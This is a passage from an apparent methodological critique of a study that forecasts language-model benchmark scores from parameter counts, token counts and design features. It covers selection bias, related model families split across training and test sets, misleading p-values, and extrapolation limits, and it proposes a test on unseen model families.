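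Cross-validation doesn't reveal the coincidence. If the forecaster leaves out any one of the six models, "yes" still goes with a forecast 2 points too low among the other five, so the correction works for the sixth and the measured error falls from 2 points to zero. For a seventh model, the correction is equally likely to make the forecast exact or to double the miss to 4 points, so the average error is still 2.

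With 92 models a perfect match is out of the question, but a partial one is enough. The correlation between a meaningless feature and the forecast errors of 92 models is typically about 0.1 in one direction or the other. The largest of 49 such correlations would be about 0.26, and correcting the forecasts with that feature would lower the measured error by about 3%:

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.26^2} \approx 0.034$$

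This is only a rough guide, because trees can fit more complicated coincidences than a straight line can, while many of the 49 features overlap, which leaves fewer independent chances of a match. Even so, selection alone could explain the 3% reduction on MathQA, which used two added features, or the 9% reduction on Winogrande, which used seven. It probably wouldn't explain the 28% reduction on LAMBADA, which also used only two.

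*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* suggests what happens when selection and testing use different data. It searched for a small set of tasks from which to predict a model family's scores on all the others, using one family to guide the search and different ones for most of the testing. Greedy selection was unstable, and adding more tasks sometimes made the forecasts worse. At 42 tasks, greedy selection did worse than the best of 5,000 random sets. Liu and colleagues' procedure could hardly reveal such a problem.

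### Relatives on both sides of a split

Random shuffling often puts related models in both the training and test sets. The collection includes eight pairs of Pythia models. In each pair, one model was trained on the original text and the other on the deduplicated version, with the same N and about the same D. When one of a pair is in the test set, the other is in the training set about two thirds of the time. On average, about 11 of the 16 other Pythia models are in the training set too. Even in a family of three, a test model has at least one relative in the training set 89% of the time.

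The scale-only predictor also benefits from having relatives of the test models in the training set, so relatives don't necessarily exaggerate the gain from the added features. But they can, because the features can make a family easier to recognise. Suppose the Pythia models score 5 points lower on LAMBADA than their size suggests. The trees can learn from the Pythia models in the training set to subtract 5 points when a model combines parallel layers with a certain share of code. That correction then works for the Pythia models in the test group, even if neither parallel layers nor code contributes to the low scores.

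Leaving a whole family out of the training set tests whether the correction works for new families. Without any Pythia models, the trees would have to learn about parallel layers largely from the CodeGen models, many of which Salesforce trained on much more code. If the features still improved the forecasts for Pythia, they would contain information that transfers between families. If the forecasts got worse, much of the original gain probably came from recognising models from the same family.

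Liu and colleagues report no such test. Their 92 models belong to roughly 30 families, depending on how one counts, and many families have only one model. Members of a family share most of their design and data, so the number of independent examples for judging those features is closer to 30 than to 92.

### What the p-values measure

All thirteen gains are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.014 and 3 × 10⁻²². Each one comes from a paired t-test on the 50 reshuffles, which divides the average gain by its standard error:

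$$t = \frac{\text{average gain}}{\text{standard deviation of the gain} \,/\, \sqrt{\text{number of reshuffles}}}$$

A forecaster can make the p-value as small as they like by adding reshuffles, without testing any additional models. Suppose the features lower the error by 0.1 points on average, and this gain has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across reshuffles. With 50 reshuffles, t is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.001. With 5,000 reshuffles, t is 35 and the p-value is practically zero.

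The test also treats the 50 results as independent, but they all come from the same scores. Any two training sets from different shuffles share about two thirds of their models.

A small p-value therefore means that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky division of these models into three groups, but it doesn't show whether the gain would appear in a different collection of models. Finding out would require measuring how much the gain varies between models, or preferably between families. Liu and colleagues adjusted the p-values for making thirteen comparisons, which addresses a different problem.

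A gain can have a low p-value and still be too small to matter much in practice. On MathQA, the error falls by only 0.08 points (Brier score multiplied by 100), with a p-value of 0.00016. The p-value for XNLI, 0.014, looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the results. It is the highest of the thirteen, yet the listed gain is 0.81 points and the intervals on both errors are only 0.11 either way.

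### Models beyond the largest in the collection

Because boosted trees can't extrapolate, their forecasts can be far too low for models much larger than those they were fitted to. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises by 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and the largest models in the fitting data have 100 billion parameters and score 70%. A model ten times larger, trained on the same number of tokens, should score about 78%, but the trees would forecast about 70%.

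The added features can't supply the missing 8 points, because the trees learned the features' effects from smaller models. The features might not lower the average error either. Suppose that, without this 8-point error, the forecasts for several such models would miss by 4 points in either direction, and the features would reduce this to 3. Adding the 8 points of error in one direction makes the misses 4 and 12 points without the features and 5 and 11 with them, so the average is 8 in both cases.

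A random split puts about two of the six models with more than 50 billion parameters in the test group, so the forecast for every large model depends on the other four.

Small models can also fall outside the intended range, which ends at about 3 trillion tokens. The data Ruan and colleagues collected list 15 trillion for Llama 3, including the version with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 is among the 92 models, so the trees were fit to a few examples with very high token counts, but these would give little basis for predicting how the scores of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would differ from those of one trained on 15 trillion.

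A formula that keeps rising with N and D would at least correctly predict the direction in which scores change. Liu and colleagues suggest developing such a formula that can also use design features, but leave this to future work.

### Release dates, missing data and selective release

A feature that only reflects a model's age can improve forecasts until the pattern changes. Suppose models with RMSNorm score 4 points higher than their size suggests, only because most of them are recent and have better data. The trees will add 4 points for RMSNorm. If nearly all new models use RMSNorm, those with poor data get the same 4 points as the rest, so the feature no longer helps to tell new models apart. If typical data have also improved further, the forecasts will tend to be too low.

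Missing documentation can cause a similar problem. Suppose the developers who kept their data mix secret before 2025 were mostly large companies with strong models. The trees would then learn to raise the forecast whenever the share of code is missing. A model from a small laboratory that just hadn't written up its data would get the same increase.

Ruan and colleagues had much less to fill in, since under 1% of their benchmark scores were missing. They also estimated the missing values with a method fitted only to the training models, so the test models couldn't influence it.

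The need for public parameter and token counts also leaves out many commercial models, and the results may not apply to them.

Developers also decide which models to release. The PET-PEESE correction can't account for designs that perform very badly or very well but that developers never trained or reported. Liu and colleagues say they can't comment on these designs because nobody can observe them.

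The lack of data on unreleased models is a particular problem when planning a training run. Suppose a developer trains three designs of the same size, which score 50%, 55% and 60%, and releases only the best. If other developers do the same, a predictor fitted to released models will forecast about 60% for the next model of this size. That forecast is reasonable for another released model but too optimistic for a planned run, because the average run scores 55%.

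Liu and colleagues describe their small confirmatory runs as preliminary evidence that the method could help predict good design decisions. But those runs compared the effects of different data mixes and didn't test how accurately the predictor forecasts the scores of new models.

### Tests on unseen families and stronger models

Researchers have tested other kinds of forecast more strictly. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. Their preferred method picks questions that track the total score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression that uses the answers to single questions and pairs of questions.

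They chose the questions and fitted the regression using 30 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, then tested it on others. In one experiment, the test models came from a family with no members among the 30. In another, the 30 models came from the weaker half of the leaderboard and the test models were the top 30%. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks for the first experiment and seven for the second:

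| Method | Ordinary split, six benchmarks | New family | Ordinary split, seven benchmarks | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 10.54 |
| Statistical model of question difficulty | 1.83 | 2.08 | 1.85 | 3.67 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 3.40 | 4.23 | 3.77 | 9.04 |
| Random questions, plain average | 2.77 | 2.68 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| Random questions, corrected using other models' answers | 2.39 | 2.46 | 2.38 | 2.89 |

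For a new model family, the preferred method was as accurate as before, while the third method's error rose by about a quarter. For stronger models, the preferred method's error rose almost sevenfold, to more than three times that of a plain average over random questions. The patterns its regression had learned from weaker models made its forecasts worse. Since this method uses a regression and no trees, replacing the trees in the 92-model study with a regression wouldn't guarantee good extrapolation.

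The good result for new families probably doesn't apply to forecasts from design features. Bowyer and colleagues had the new model's own answers to a tenth of the questions, and these already reflect whatever is unusual about its family. A forecaster who knows only N, D and the design has no such information. The result also comes from only five held-out families.

The 2023 BIG-bench study is closer to that situation. In it, a small neural network predicted scores from the model's family, its parameter count, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The data had 56,143 results from 51 models in six families. On results held out at random, the network's predictions had an R-squared above 0.95.

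A random split makes prediction easy, since the network might have to predict a model's score with two solved examples when its training data includes the scores with one and three. In the strictest test, the researchers removed all results for certain model families on certain tasks, at every model size and number of examples. R-squared fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of the variation rose from about 5% to 14%. That would make the typical error about two thirds larger if the scores were equally spread out in both tests. Boosted trees were about as accurate as the network on the random split, but their accuracy fell more as the tests became stricter.

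Even in the strictest test, the predictor had access to the same families' scores on other tasks. The test of Sloth, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues that gives each family its own starting level, similarly used scores from the smallest model in each test family. Both tests are easier than forecasting scores for a family with no known scores.

Hu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for forecasts from loss. They found that error rose roughly fourfold on new model families. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for the all-features predictor, so it is unclear which of these results it would resemble.

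Fewer studies split models by date, fitting on older models and testing on newer ones. Ruan and colleagues' published formulas and the compute-based boundaries of Zhang, Jin and colleagues mostly stayed accurate on later models. However, the formulas used each new model's scores on other benchmarks, and the boundaries only predict an upper limit.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the share of models held out for testing from 60% to 5%, to check whether their results depended on where they divided weaker models from stronger ones. In most cases, forecasts from other benchmark scores needed fewer training models to become accurate than forecasts from compute did. A similar check would show how much the gain from design features depends on having models almost as strong as the target in the training set.

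### A test with new families

Liu and colleagues have released their code and data, so a first check needs no new models. Someone could leave out one model family at a time, repeat the greedy selection on the remaining families, and forecast the scores of the omitted family. This would address selection bias and the problem of having related models in both the training and test sets, but not changes over time.

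Measuring the gain for new models would take a further test:

1. List the dense base models released after 2024 that have public values of N and D. These include base versions of OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which Bowyer and colleagues used in their coding experiments.
2. Remove any older relatives of these models from the 92. Earlier OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models are all in the collection, so the new ones wouldn't otherwise count as unseen families.
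3. Choose the features using only the remaining models, fit both predictors, and publish them before testing the new models. The published version should also fix how to code missing data shares.
4. Run the new models on the same benchmarks with the same prompts and scoring rules.
5. Compare the all-features predictor with the best forecast from N and D alone, whether that uses trees or a log-linear formula. Choose between the two before seeing the new scores.
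6. Average the gain within each family first, then across families, so that a family with many sizes doesn't dominate. Report models outside the original range of sizes and token counts separately.

The forecaster could estimate the uncertainty in the average gain by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole model families, with replacement, and recalculating the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages gives a range that reflects differences between families, which the published p-values don't reflect.

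The number of families needed depends on how much the gain varies between them. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a true gain of 0.94 points, as on GSM8K, would require about 40 families for the average gain to be twice its standard error. A true gain of 2.66 points, as on LAMBADA, would require only five or six.

LAMBADA is therefore the best benchmark to test first. If the share of code and the block type still lowered the error by about a quarter on new model families, they would be useful for forecasting. If they lowered it by only a few percent, most of the 28% reduction came from recognising related models, from lucky selection or from patterns that don't hold for models after 2024.
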